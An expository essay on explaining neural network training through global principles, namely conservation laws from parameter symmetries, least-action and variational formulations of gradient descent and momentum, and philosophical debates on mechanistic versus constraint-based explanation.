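# Global, non-mechanistic explanations of how neural networks learn

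## What a global explanation of training would be

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large networks have billions of them, and training sets their values. A program compares the network's outputs with a set of examples, computes a single number (the loss) that measures how badly they fit, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Usually a vast number of settings would fit the examples about equally well, and it is not obvious from the procedure which of them training will reach.

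A global explanation of training derives some feature of the outcome from something that holds for the whole run, without following the run step by step. The starting point might be a symmetry of the loss, a quantity that training cannot change, or a quantity that the path or its end point minimises. Physics has many such explanations. For example, a planet's orbit around the sun stays in one plane because its angular momentum is constant, and an astronomer can know this without calculating the orbit. Researchers have proposed a fair number of principles of this kind for neural networks. Whether these principles explain training or only summarise it depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what one expects of an explanation.

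### A network with two weights

A very small network is enough to show what is at issue. It multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and the result by a weight $b$, so that $f(x) = abx$. Suppose the training examples all lie on the line $y = sx$, and the inputs have an average square of one. Half the average squared error is then

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2 .$$

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Writing $e = s - ab$ for the remaining error, the slopes are $-be$ for $a$ and $-ae$ for $b$. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

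$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\, b e, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\, a e .$$

If $\eta$ shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jagged sequence of points approaches a smooth curve. This limit is gradient flow:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a e .$$

These equations also arise in much bigger networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* that when a network has no nonlinear step between its layers, its training from certain starting points splits into independent copies of exactly this pair of equations.

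Now let $s = 2$. Every pair with $ab = 2$ gives zero loss, including $(1, 2)$, $(2, 1)$, $(4, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and infinitely many others. Which pair does gradient flow reach from $a = \sqrt{3}$, $b = 0$?

One could solve the equations, but there is a shortcut. The loss depends on the weights only through their product, so doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves it unchanged, as does any other change of the form $a \to \lambda a$, $b \to b/\lambda$. This is a parameter symmetry. For $\lambda$ close to one it moves the weights in the direction $(a, -b)$. The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it, and gradient flow never moves that way:

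$$a\frac{da}{dt} - b\frac{db}{dt} = 0, \qquad \text{so } a^2 - b^2 \text{ is constant.}$$

The constant is 3 at the start, so it is also 3 at the end. Only two pairs satisfy both $ab = 2$ and $a^2 - b^2 = 3$: $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The weights follow a smooth path, so $a$ could become negative only by passing through zero, where $a^2 - b^2$ cannot equal 3. Training reaches zero loss here, so it ends at $(2, 1)$. Saxe and colleagues describe this geometrically, with the weights following a hyperbola of constant $a^2 - b^2$ until it meets the curve $ab = s$. They credit the conserved quantity to Noether's theorem, which ties conservation laws in physics to symmetries.

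The same fact also follows from the updates. At every instant, $a^2$ and $b^2$ both grow at the rate $2abe$, so their difference is constant.

### One fact in optics, explained twice

Physicists have lived with pairs of explanations like this for centuries. A ray of light that passes from air into water bends at the surface. Fermat's principle accounts for the bend by supposing that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. Let the ray start at height $h_1$ above the surface and end at depth $h_2$, a horizontal distance $d$ away, and let it cross the surface at $x$. With speeds $v_1$ in air and $v_2$ in water, the journey takes

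$$T(x) = \frac{\sqrt{h_1^2 + x^2}}{v_1} + \frac{\sqrt{h_2^2 + (d-x)^2}}{v_2},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\sin\theta_1 / v_1 = \sin\theta_2 / v_2$, the law of refraction, where the angles are those between the ray and the vertical. The derivation contains no claim about what light is.

According to the University of Virginia lecture notes *Fermat's Principle of Least Time*, Alhazen had stated essentially the same principle, that light takes the fastest route, in about 1000, and it seemed very mysterious when people first discussed it at length in the 1600s. Newton took light to be a stream of particles, and it was unclear how a particle could work out the fastest route before setting off. MathPages' *Paths Not Taken* raises the same worry about a single photon. It also corrects the word "least", because the path only has to be stationary, meaning that a small change of route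 leaves the travel time unchanged to first order. The time may therefore be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

The answer came from treating light as a wave, as Huygens had. MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time* describes light as reaching its destination by every path at once, with each path contributing an arrow whose direction depends on the path's length. Away from the quickest path, neighbouring paths differ enough that their arrows point in all directions and roughly cancel. Close to it, the travel time hardly varies from one path to the next, so the arrows line up and produce nearly all the brightness. This explanation requires no foresight, and it implies that an obstacle well away from the quickest path makes almost no difference to the brightness at the destination. The wave account also shows where Fermat's principle stops applying. Light that passes through a gap about as narrow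 as its wavelength spreads out instead of following a single least-time ray, which the principle does not predict.

The puzzle is sharper in mechanics, where the two accounts are mathematically equivalent. For a particle of mass $m$ at position $q$ with kinetic energy $K$ and potential energy $V$, the action of a path is the integral of $K - V$ over time. If the action is stationary among all paths with the same end points, the particle obeys Newton's equation, $m\, d^2q/dt^2 = -dV/dq$, and the converse also holds. No measurement of the particle's motion could favour one statement over the other, so their supporters can only disagree about which one explains the motion. Max Planck thought this question was open. *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (Lange, 2011) quotes him in a footnote as reporting in 1922 that physicists usually treated least action as "a true but dispensable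 appendix" to theories of local influence, though he himself doubted that so simple a law could hold by mere accident. Several researchers have tried to write an action for training too.

### Constraint or mechanism

On one view, explaining something means describing the mechanism that produces it. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, a nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing its voltage. An explanation of this kind is incomplete if any step between the start and the end is missing. Machamer and colleagues were writing about molecular biology and neurobiology, and they explicitly did not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms.

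Kaplan and Craver (2011) go further in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, holding that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism, and otherwise just redescribes it. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the example of Ptolemy's models, which trace the paths of the planets across the sky without explaining them. On this view, the constancy of $a^2 - b^2$ in the two-weight network would be an accurate pattern, but the explanation would lie in the updates.

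Some philosophers of neuroscience criticise the requirement. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that a particular mathematical model is explanatory and that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate it. She classes it as a minimal model, meaning that it omits the details that differ between systems with the same behaviour.

Lange's defence of explanation from principles starts with Archimedes' principle, that water pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water the body displaces. The mechanical explanation uses pressure, which rises with depth at a rate $\rho g$, the density of the water times the strength of gravity. For an upright cylinder of height $h$ and end area $A$, the push on the bottom exceeds the push on the top by $A\rho g h$, which is the weight of a cylinder of water of that size. The other explanation uses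 energy and does not need to describe how the water pushes. If a force $F$ raises the body very slowly by a distance $d$, a parcel of water of the same shape sinks by $d$ to fill the space. The work done equals the gain in potential energy, $Fd = M_{\text{body}}\,gd - M_{\text{water}}\,gd$, so $F$ is smaller than the body's weight by the weight of the displaced water.

Before defending the energy argument, Lange raises an objection to it. The argument uses only the fact that gravity conserves energy. If the general law of energy conservation is just a list (gravity conserves energy, electricity conserves energy, and so on), with a separate reason for each entry, then the law of gravity explains the result, and the explanation is from below rather than from above. Lange would call such a general law a coincidence, even though it follows strictly from the laws of physics. He calls a law a constraint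 if it would still have held had there been additional kinds of force, and only a constraint can explain the results that follow from it.

If energy conservation is a constraint, it adds something to the explanation that no amount of detail about pressure could. The pressure argument depends on the assumption that water left to itself stays still. Energy conservation rules out a further force that would set still water circulating, which Newton's second law does not. The energy argument also involves the displaced water as a single thing, because that water sinks as the body rises. In the pressure calculation, $h$, $A$ and $\rho g$ enter separately, and their product just happens to equal the weight of the displaced water.

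Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles*, leaves it to science to determine whether the conservation laws really are constraints. Science has not yet settled some cases. For example, conservation of baryon number would explain the proton's stability if it followed from a deeper symmetry, but would explain nothing if it merely reflected the particular interactions that exist.

When Lange's criterion is applied to training, the natural counterpart of an additional force is a different dataset or a different loss, and anyone can test the effect of such a change by experiment. Gradient flow still conserves $a^2 - b^2$ if we change the data, or if we replace the squared error with any other smooth loss that depends on the weights only through $ab$. The law is therefore a constraint with respect to data and loss. But the quantity may drift under a different update rule, so with respect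 to the choice of optimiser the law looks more like a coincidence. Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, argues that the same law can play either role, depending on the context in which someone uses it, without "really" being one or the other. That seems the better description for training, where a conservation law holds over a certain range of changes, and we have to state that range before we can tell how much the law explains.

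The mechanist still has a good reply. The mechanism of training is fully known, and in this case it takes only two lines to write down. The symmetry argument assumed that the weights move along the gradient, so the conservation law depends on the update rule. By Lange's own standard, a regularity that merely follows from the particular law at work is not more fundamental than that law. In optics, moreover, the wave account revealed when the principle fails.

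The best answer from Lange's side is that the symmetry gives one reason why $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant in every run. Someone who follows the updates on a thousand datasets will see it stay constant each time, but the record of each run explains only that run. With two weights the contrast is faint, since the cancellation of the two $2abe$ terms is itself a general argument and hardly longer than the symmetry argument. The contrast matters more in a network whose updates nobody could write out in a form that a person can understand.

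Training also differs from physics in a way that slightly favours Lange's view, because once the network, the data and the training rule are fixed, the course of training is a matter of mathematics. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some facts explain because they are necessary in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws. One such fact is that fifty-two cards cannot be dealt evenly to three players, and describing how the dealer's hands move would add nothing to the explanation. A theorem about every possible training run has some of the same force.

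### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

In writing about neural networks, "mechanistic" can refer to two things. One is the course of training, update by update. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing about this process is hidden, because researchers know the equations and can record every weight and gradient. The obstacle to understanding it is complexity. A complete log of a training run would leave none of the gaps that trouble mechanists, but few people would accept it as an explanation of why the network came out as it did. Mechanists need not accept it either. Kaplan and Craver, as Ross summarizes them, hold that a model explains better as it includes more of the relevant detail, but it is hard to know which details in a log of a billion weights are relevant.

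The other thing is the machinery inside the finished network, which mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, though many of its researchers assume that a network's internal activity encodes meaningful variables ("features"), that successive layers combine these in "circuits", and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person could understand. In the two-weight network, the whole circuit is "multiply by $a$, then by $b$". Someone could know this and still not know why training stopped at $(2, 1)$, just as they could have a full history of a large network's updates and not know what the network computes.

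Researchers' labels don't reliably show whether they favour mechanistic explanations. Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for the physics-like theory of training that they see emerging, and they contrast it with interpretability, which they compare to biology. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published with the paper, Jamie Simon called learning mechanics a "fundamental, mechanistic, mathematical science" of how networks learn and behave, although the contrast with interpretability might suggest a non-mechanistic programme. He seems to mean mechanics as physicists use the word, and classical mechanics includes conservation laws and the principle of least action as well as forces.

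### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a strong global explanation of training from a weak one.

1. Can one derive the result without solving the dynamics?
2. Does it rule out outcomes that were otherwise possible?
3. Does it hold in training as engineers practise it?
4. Does it bear on the function that the network learns?

The first two guard against trivial principles. A principle adds little if someone has to compute the trajectory before noticing that it minimised some quantity. And every end point minimises something, such as the distance to that same point, so a minimum principle is empty unless the quantity can be specified in advance and the principle excludes places where training could otherwise have gone. The conservation of $a^2 - b^2$ does well on both counts, since it took one line to derive and eliminated all but one of infinitely many solutions.

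The law does less well on the third question. With steps of finite size, each update multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 e^2$. Starting from $(\sqrt{3}, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step reduces this difference from 3 to 2.88, and training ends near $(1.96, 1.02)$, slightly off the $(2, 1)$ that the law predicts. Practical optimisers also depart from gradient flow in other ways, such as estimating the gradient from a random sample of the data at each step or averaging it with earlier gradients.

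This example does worst on the fourth question. The pairs $(2, 1)$, $(1.96, 1.02)$ and $(4, \tfrac{1}{2})$ all give the function $f(x) = 2x$, up to rounding, so the law determines which of these equivalent pairs the network reaches, but not which function it has at the end of training. The law does affect how quickly the network learns that function. The product $ab$ changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)e$, and for a given product the sum $a^2 + b^2$ is larger when the two weights are further apart in size, so a network that starts with unequal weights learns faster than one that starts with weights of similar size.

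## Training as a path of least action

Physicists call the quantity inside an action integral the Lagrangian. For a single particle it is the $K - V$ of the previous section, but other systems have other Lagrangians. To apply the idea to training, let $\theta$ stand for the whole list of a network's weights, so that a training run is the path of one point through a space with a dimension for every weight. Write $\dot\theta$ for the point's velocity and $\ddot\theta$ for its acceleration. With a Lagrangian $\Lambda(\theta, \dot\theta, t)$, the action of a path from time $t_1$ to time $t_2$ is

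$$S[\theta] = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \Lambda(\theta, \dot\theta, t)\, dt .$$

Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Noether*, give the textbook method for finding the paths that make this stationary. Cut the time into short intervals, so that the path becomes a list of positions and the action becomes an ordinary function of them. Hold the two ends fixed, and set the slope with respect to every position in between to zero. Each position affects the Lagrangian directly, and also through the velocities just before and just after it. As the intervals shrink, the two velocity terms combine into a rate of change, and the condition becomes the Euler–Lagrange equation:

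$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial \dot\theta} = \frac{\partial \Lambda}{\partial \theta} .$$

With $\Lambda = \tfrac12 m\|\dot\theta\|^2 - V(\theta)$ this is Newton's equation, $m\ddot\theta = -\nabla V$.

Putting the loss $L$ in place of $V$ does not produce gradient flow. Newton's equation determines the acceleration, so the motion depends on a starting position and velocity, whereas gradient flow determines the velocity and needs only a starting position. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, regard this difference as the source of the gap between physics and learning. A frictionless particle also keeps $K + V$ constant, so it speeds up as the loss falls and then rolls up the other side of the valley. Under gradient flow, by contrast, the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$ until the gradient vanishes. Betti and Gori (2019), in *Least Action Principles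 and Well-Posed Learning Problems*, point out that the weights could not settle in a minimum without friction, and that no choice of $V$ supplies it. Friction comes instead from a Lagrangian that depends explicitly on time.

### Training with friction

Multiply the mechanical Lagrangian by a factor that grows with time:

$$\Lambda = e^{\mu t/m}\left(\tfrac12 m\|\dot\theta\|^2 - L(\theta)\right).$$

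On the left of the Euler–Lagrange equation, the derivative now acts on the exponential as well as on the velocity, which gives $e^{\mu t/m}(m\ddot\theta + \mu\dot\theta)$. The right side is $-e^{\mu t/m}\nabla L$. The exponentials cancel, leaving a particle with friction $\mu$:

$$m\ddot\theta + \mu\dot\theta = -\nabla L .$$

This is a good approximation to a method that engineers use all the time. In gradient descent with momentum, also called the heavy ball method, each step adds a fraction $\rho$ of the previous step to the usual move against the gradient. Tanaka and Kunin show that even plain gradient descent behaves as if the weights had a little mass. If a smooth path passes through the points that the algorithm visits, then $\theta(t+\eta) \approx \theta + \eta\dot\theta + \tfrac12\eta^2\ddot\theta$, and putting this into the update gives

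$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\ddot\theta + \dot\theta = -\nabla L .$$

The first term is called implicit acceleration. With momentum, the mass becomes $\eta(1+\rho)/2$ and the friction $1-\rho$, so a learning rate of 0.1 and a $\rho$ of 0.9 give a mass of 0.095 and a friction of 0.1. The action includes this mass, and in that respect it describes real training better than gradient flow, which is the limit of zero mass. However, the calculation drops higher powers of $\eta$ and assumes that every step uses the exact gradient. The Lagrangian also breaks down as the mass goes to zero, because $\mu/m$ grows without bound, so one has to derive a result for a small mass before taking the limit.

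In 2016 Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan put a large family of such methods into one formula, the Bregman Lagrangian:

$$\Lambda = e^{\alpha+\gamma}\left(D_\psi(\theta + e^{-\alpha}\dot\theta,\ \theta) - e^{\beta} L(\theta)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are functions of time, and $D_\psi(y,x) = \psi(y) - \psi(x) - \nabla\psi(x)\cdot(y-x)$ measures how far $y$ is from $x$. With $\psi(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$, it is half the squared distance. *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand, 2021) summarises the main result, which is that if $\dot\gamma = e^\alpha$ and $\dot\beta \le e^\alpha$, the remaining error on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\beta}$. One choice gives $t^3(\tfrac12\|\dot\theta\|^2 - L)$, whose equation of motion has a friction of $3/t$. This equation is the continuous-time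 form of Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method, and its error falls like $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for gradient flow.

### Where the minimum fails

It would be natural to read all this as showing that training with momentum takes the path of least action. A single weight is enough to show why that is wrong. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 k\theta^2$ with $k = 1$, the mass 1 and the friction 0.2. The equation of motion is

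$$\ddot\theta + 0.2\,\dot\theta + \theta = 0,$$

and its solutions, $\theta = Ce^{-0.1t}\cos(0.995t + \varphi)$, swing back and forth across the minimum as they die away. The friction is a realistic value. To converge fast on a loss with several weights, one sets it to twice the square root of the smallest curvature, which is 0.2 if another weight has a curvature of 0.01.

Now compare the true path with a neighbour $\theta + h$, where $h$ is zero at time 0 and at time $T$. Since $\theta$ satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation, the terms linear in $h$ cancel, and the difference in action is exactly

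$$S[\theta+h] - S[\theta] = \tfrac12\int_0^T e^{0.2t}\left(\dot h^2 - h^2\right)dt = \tfrac12\int_0^T\left(\dot u^2 - 0.99\,u^2\right)dt ,$$

where the second form comes from substituting $h = e^{-0.1t}u$. For a wave $u = A\sin(n\pi t/T)$ the integral gives

$$\frac{A^2T}{4}\left(\frac{n^2\pi^2}{T^2} - 0.99\right).$$

Any permitted $u$ is a sum of such waves, and each wave contributes to the action independently. The true path is therefore a strict minimum only if the bracket is positive for $n = 1$, which requires $T < \pi/\sqrt{0.99} \approx 3.16$. Over a time of 4, the $n = 1$ wave lowers the action by $0.37A^2$ and the $n = 2$ wave raises it by $1.48A^2$, so the path is a saddle point. Because $A$ can be as large as we like, the action has no minimum.

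The time 3.16 is half a period of the oscillation. Similarly, a great-circle route on a globe stops being the shortest once it passes the point opposite its start. Zhang and colleagues prove for quadratic losses that, with mass 1 and constant friction $\mu$, the path minimises the action only over times up to $2\pi/\sqrt{4k - \mu^2}$, where $k$ is now the largest curvature. If $\mu \ge 2\sqrt{k}$, the path minimises the action over any time, but then the weights no longer oscillate and the method loses its speed advantage. For Nesterov's friction of $3/t$, they show that the path is a saddle point of the action over any interval longer than $\sqrt{40/k}$. They were correcting a claim in a 2018 lecture by Jordan. Tanaka and Kunin also describe the action as minimised, though their derivations use only the fact that it is stationary.

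Zhang and colleagues suspected that the path might again be a local minimum of the action late in training if the curvature fades to zero near the solution. Morteza and Wright (2026), in *When Are Nesterov Trajectories Eventually Locally Minimizing?*, tested this idea on losses of the form $\|\theta\|^p/p$. They found that, among all $p \ge 2$, only $p = 4$ makes Nesterov's path, started from rest away from the solution, a local minimum on every sufficiently late interval. The result depends on the curvature multiplied by $t^2$. For $p = 4$ this product goes to zero. For smaller $p$ the weights keep oscillating around the solution. For larger $p$ they approach it without ever crossing it, but so slowly that the product in the steepest direction settles at $4 - 4/(p-2)^2$, which is too large for the path to be a minimum. This last case is a little surprising, because Zhang and colleagues had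 blamed oscillations for the failure in the quadratic case.

There is a more basic difficulty. The action principle compares paths that share both end points, while someone who starts a training run knows only where it begins. One can't use the principle to find out which zero-loss setting a run will reach, or which function the network will compute there, because the end point is part of the question. Betti and Gori address this with a different functional, adapted from a result of Liero and Stefanelli in mechanics:

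$$W_\varepsilon[\theta] = \int_0^T e^{-t/\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 m}{2}\|\ddot\theta\|^2 + \frac{\varepsilon\mu}{2}\|\dot\theta\|^2 + L(\theta)\right)dt .$$

This functional has a true minimum among paths with a given starting position and velocity. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the minimising path must also meet conditions at the final time. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, these conditions disappear and the path satisfies the equation of the particle with friction. Momentum therefore has a true minimum principle, but it requires an extra limit.

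### A functional that vanishes on gradient flow

Gradient flow has a functional of its own, provided one is willing to build it out of the equation:

$$R[\theta] = \int_0^T \|\dot\theta + \nabla L(\theta)\|^2\, dt .$$

This is the Onsager–Machlup functional, after Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup, who studied random fluctuations in physical systems in the 1950s. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$ throughout. Gradient flow therefore minimises it over any length of time, with only the starting point fixed. But finding the minimising path means solving $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$, the original problem. The functional fails the first of the four tests, and it rules out no end point that the equation allows.

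It is more useful when noise pushes the weights off the gradient-flow path. If the noise is weak and equally strong in every direction, the probability of a path falls exponentially as $R$ grows. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\dot\theta + \nabla L\|^2 = \|\dot\theta - \nabla L\|^2 + 4\frac{dL}{dt},$$

so any path that climbs from the floor of a valley to a pass higher by $\Delta L$ has an $R$ of at least $4\Delta L$, whichever way it goes and however long it takes. Nobody has to solve an equation of motion to get this bound, which limits how often noise will carry the weights out of the valley. The noise in actual training is generally not the same in every direction, so the bound does not transfer directly.

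### One step at a time

Gradient descent also minimises something at each step. Tanaka and Kunin write the update as

$$\theta_{n+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\nabla L(\theta_n)\cdot\theta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta - \theta_n\|^2\right].$$

The first term is a linear approximation of the loss around $\theta_n$, and the second penalizes distance from $\theta_n$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\nabla L(\theta_n)$. If we use the actual loss instead of the linear approximation, the gradient is evaluated at $\theta_{n+1}$ instead of $\theta_n$. On the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ with $\eta = 0.5$, that version multiplies the weight by $2/3$ at each step, while ordinary gradient descent multiplies it by $1/2$. Both approach the same gradient flow as $\eta$ shrinks.

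This principle needs no end point, and changing the measure of distance gives different algorithms. If a matrix $G$ weights the squared distance, the step becomes $-\eta G^{-1}\nabla L$. When $G$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the network's predictions, this is natural gradient descent. However, the principle covers only one step at a time. A sequence of individually optimal steps may still lead to a poor solution, and finding out where it leads requires running the training.

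### The triviality objection

The Onsager–Machlup construction works for any rule $\dot\theta = F(\theta)$, since the integral of $\|\dot\theta - F\|^2$ is zero exactly when the weights follow the rule. Even a rule that increased the loss or moved the weights in circles would minimise such a functional, so a variational form is not evidence that training is economical in any interesting sense. The equation of motion also does not determine the action uniquely. As Zhang and colleagues note, adding the total time derivative of any function of position and time to a Lagrangian leaves the Euler–Lagrange equation unchanged.

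A result by Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, makes the objection more pressing. They show that a wide class of learning rules, namely those that improve some scalar measure of performance over a given period, can be rewritten as natural gradient descent with a suitable loss and measure of distance. In the simplest case the algebra is short. Let $g = -\nabla L$ be the downhill direction and $v$ any update with $v\cdot g > 0$. Then the matrix

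$$M = \frac{vv^{\top}}{v\cdot g} + I - \frac{gg^{\top}}{\|g\|^2}$$

is symmetric and positive definite, and $Mg = v$. So the update is a natural gradient step with $G = M^{-1}$, whatever the reason for choosing it. Calling it that adds nothing to the statement that it goes downhill, unless somebody had a reason for that $G$ beforehand.

Variational principles still have some value, but each has to meet the earlier requirement that somebody can specify the quantity in advance, and it should also yield something new.

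### What an action yields

The Bregman Lagrangian meets this standard in part. It gives a guaranteed convergence rate for a family of methods, and Zhang and colleagues list several later algorithms that grew out of it, including a simplified accelerated method for noisy gradients. It is therefore a good tool for designing algorithms, but a weaker explanation of why acceleration works. Zhang and colleagues argue that acceleration builds up over many oscillations, while the path minimises the action only over a short stretch, so minimising the action cannot explain the method's speed.

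Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, start from an objective and derive learning rules from it. In the simplest version, the best path is the one that minimises

$$J = \int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\left(\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\dot\theta\|^2 + L(\theta)\right)dt ,$$

which adds a cost for fast movement to a cost for high loss and discounts later costs at the rate $\delta$. Because the two terms are added, where mechanics subtracts one from the other, it makes sense to look for a minimum. The Euler–Lagrange equation is $\ddot\theta = \delta\dot\theta + \eta\nabla L$.

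Vastola and colleagues present this as momentum arising from planning over many steps, but both terms on the right have the opposite signs to those in the heavy-ball equation. On the loss $\tfrac12 k\theta^2$ the equation has a growing and a decaying solution, and only the decaying one has finite action. The weight therefore approaches the minimum at the rate $\sqrt{\delta^2/4 + \eta k} - \delta/2$ and never overshoots. With heavy discounting the rate is close to $\eta k/\delta$, as in gradient descent, so a direction with four times the curvature converges four times as fast. Without discounting the rate is $\sqrt{\eta k}$, and the same direction converges only twice as fast. The undiscounted case gives a rule that people do not usually consider, which Vastola and colleagues call ballistic. In tests on small image classifiers, an approximate version generally did better than stochastic gradient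 descent and similarly to or worse than Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

With further assumptions about how gradients drift during training, Vastola and colleagues also derive a rule much like Adam, including its division by a square root. The triviality objection still has some force, because the general objective leaves open the measure of distance, a background drift and a model of the loss, and different familiar rules need different choices. The optimal path can also differ from the one gradient descent takes. On a loss with two valleys, it climbs out of the shallower one to reach the deeper one, which requires knowledge of the landscape ahead. The framework explains why an engineer with certain aims might choose a rule, but they leave its connection to particular training runs as a separate, harder question.

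The other thing an action provides is a route to Noether's theorem. The theorem requires only a stationary action, so it does not matter that the path may be a saddle. The rescaling symmetry of the two-weight network leaves the loss alone but alters the kinetic energy. Tanaka and Kunin's extension of the theorem allows for this and for friction, and in this case it gives

$$m\frac{d}{dt}\left(a\dot a - b\dot b\right) + \mu\left(a\dot a - b\dot b\right) = m\left(\dot a^2 - \dot b^2\right).$$

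When the mass goes to zero, only $a\dot a = b\dot b$ remains, so $a^2 - b^2$ is conserved. For gradient flow, the symmetry of the loss gives the same result in one line. The action is more useful with momentum, where the weights have mass and the right-hand side shows what makes $a^2 - b^2$ change.

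## Quantities that gradient flow conserves

The short argument for the constancy of $a^2 - b^2$ carries over to networks of any size. It needs a symmetry that one can apply gradually, such as a rescaling by a factor that starts at one and slowly grows. Let $\psi_\alpha(\theta)$ be the weights after a change of size $\alpha$, with $\psi_0(\theta) = \theta$. If the change never affects the loss, then $L(\psi_\alpha(\theta)) = L(\theta)$ for every $\alpha$, and differentiating at $\alpha = 0$ gives

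$$\nabla L(\theta)\cdot v(\theta) = 0, \qquad v(\theta) = \left.\frac{d\psi_\alpha(\theta)}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

The vector $v(\theta)$ is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the weights. The gradient is perpendicular to it, so gradient flow satisfies $\dot\theta\cdot v(\theta) = 0$ at every moment.

So far this restricts only the velocity. A conserved quantity requires something more, namely that $v$ is itself the gradient of some function $h$. Then

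$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h\cdot\dot\theta = v\cdot\dot\theta = 0 .$$

In the two-weight network $v = (a, -b)$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12(a^2 - b^2)$, which is why the law held there.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) analyzes three symmetries that common parts of a network create regardless of the data. One comes from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw outputs $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same number to every $z_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Adding $\alpha$ to all the weights from a given hidden unit to the outputs shifts every $z_i$ equally, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged too. The direction $v$ has a one for each of these weights, so it is the gradient of their sum. The sum therefore stays constant, and the weights move within a plane.

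Another conserved quantity comes from batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights $w$ therefore doesn't change its output. Here $v = w$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, so gradient flow keeps the weights on a sphere centred at zero.

The last generalizes the rescaling symmetry of the two-weight network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the incoming weights by a positive $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda$. Dividing the outgoing weights by $\lambda$ undoes the change. This gives $v = (w_{\text{in}}, -w_{\text{out}})$, and gradient flow conserves $\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2$ for every ReLU unit.

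### Balancedness

A network without nonlinear steps has a larger set of laws. Let $f(x) = UV^\top x$ have $r$ hidden units, where column $i$ of $V$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$ and column $i$ of $U$ its outgoing weights. The loss depends only on the product $UV^\top$. If $G$ is the matrix of its slopes with respect to the entries of that product, gradient flow is

$$\dot U = -GV, \qquad \dot V = -G^\top U .$$

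Both $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ then change at the same rate, $-(U^\top G V + V^\top G^\top U)$, so the matrix $U^\top U - V^\top V$ stays constant. Each term is a Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products between the columns of $U$ or $V$. The weights are balanced when the two Gram matrices are equal, and gradient flow conserves any initial imbalance. The size of this imbalance strongly affects the kind of learning that follows.

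The diagonal entries of $U^\top U - V^\top V$ are the differences $\|u_i\|^2 - \|v_i\|^2$, which ReLU networks also conserve. The off-diagonal entries, $u_i\cdot u_j - v_i\cdot v_j$, are conserved because of symmetries that mix hidden units, and a ReLU between the layers breaks those symmetries. In deeper linear and ReLU networks, the same laws hold for every pair of adjacent layers.

### A symmetry without a law

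In mechanics, Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of the action. Gradient flow does not always have a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of the loss. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives a small example, the linear network above with $U$ and $V$ both $2\times 2$. For any invertible matrix $S$, replacing $U$ by $US$ and $V$ by $V(S^{-1})^\top$ leaves the product unchanged. $S$ has four entries, so there are four independent symmetries. But there are only three independent conserved quantities, which are the independent entries of the symmetric matrix $U^\top U - V^\top V$.

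The rotation is the exception, because its $v$ is not the gradient of any smooth function. It turns every row $(p, q)$ of $U$ and $V$ by the same angle, so the corresponding part of $v$ is $(q, -p)$. If this were the gradient of a smooth function $h$, we would have $\partial h/\partial p = q$ and $\partial h/\partial q = -p$. The mixed second derivative would then be $1$ in one order and $-1$ in the other, but for a smooth function the two must be equal. Geometrically, the arrows of $v$ run in circles around the origin, so $h$ would have to rise all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

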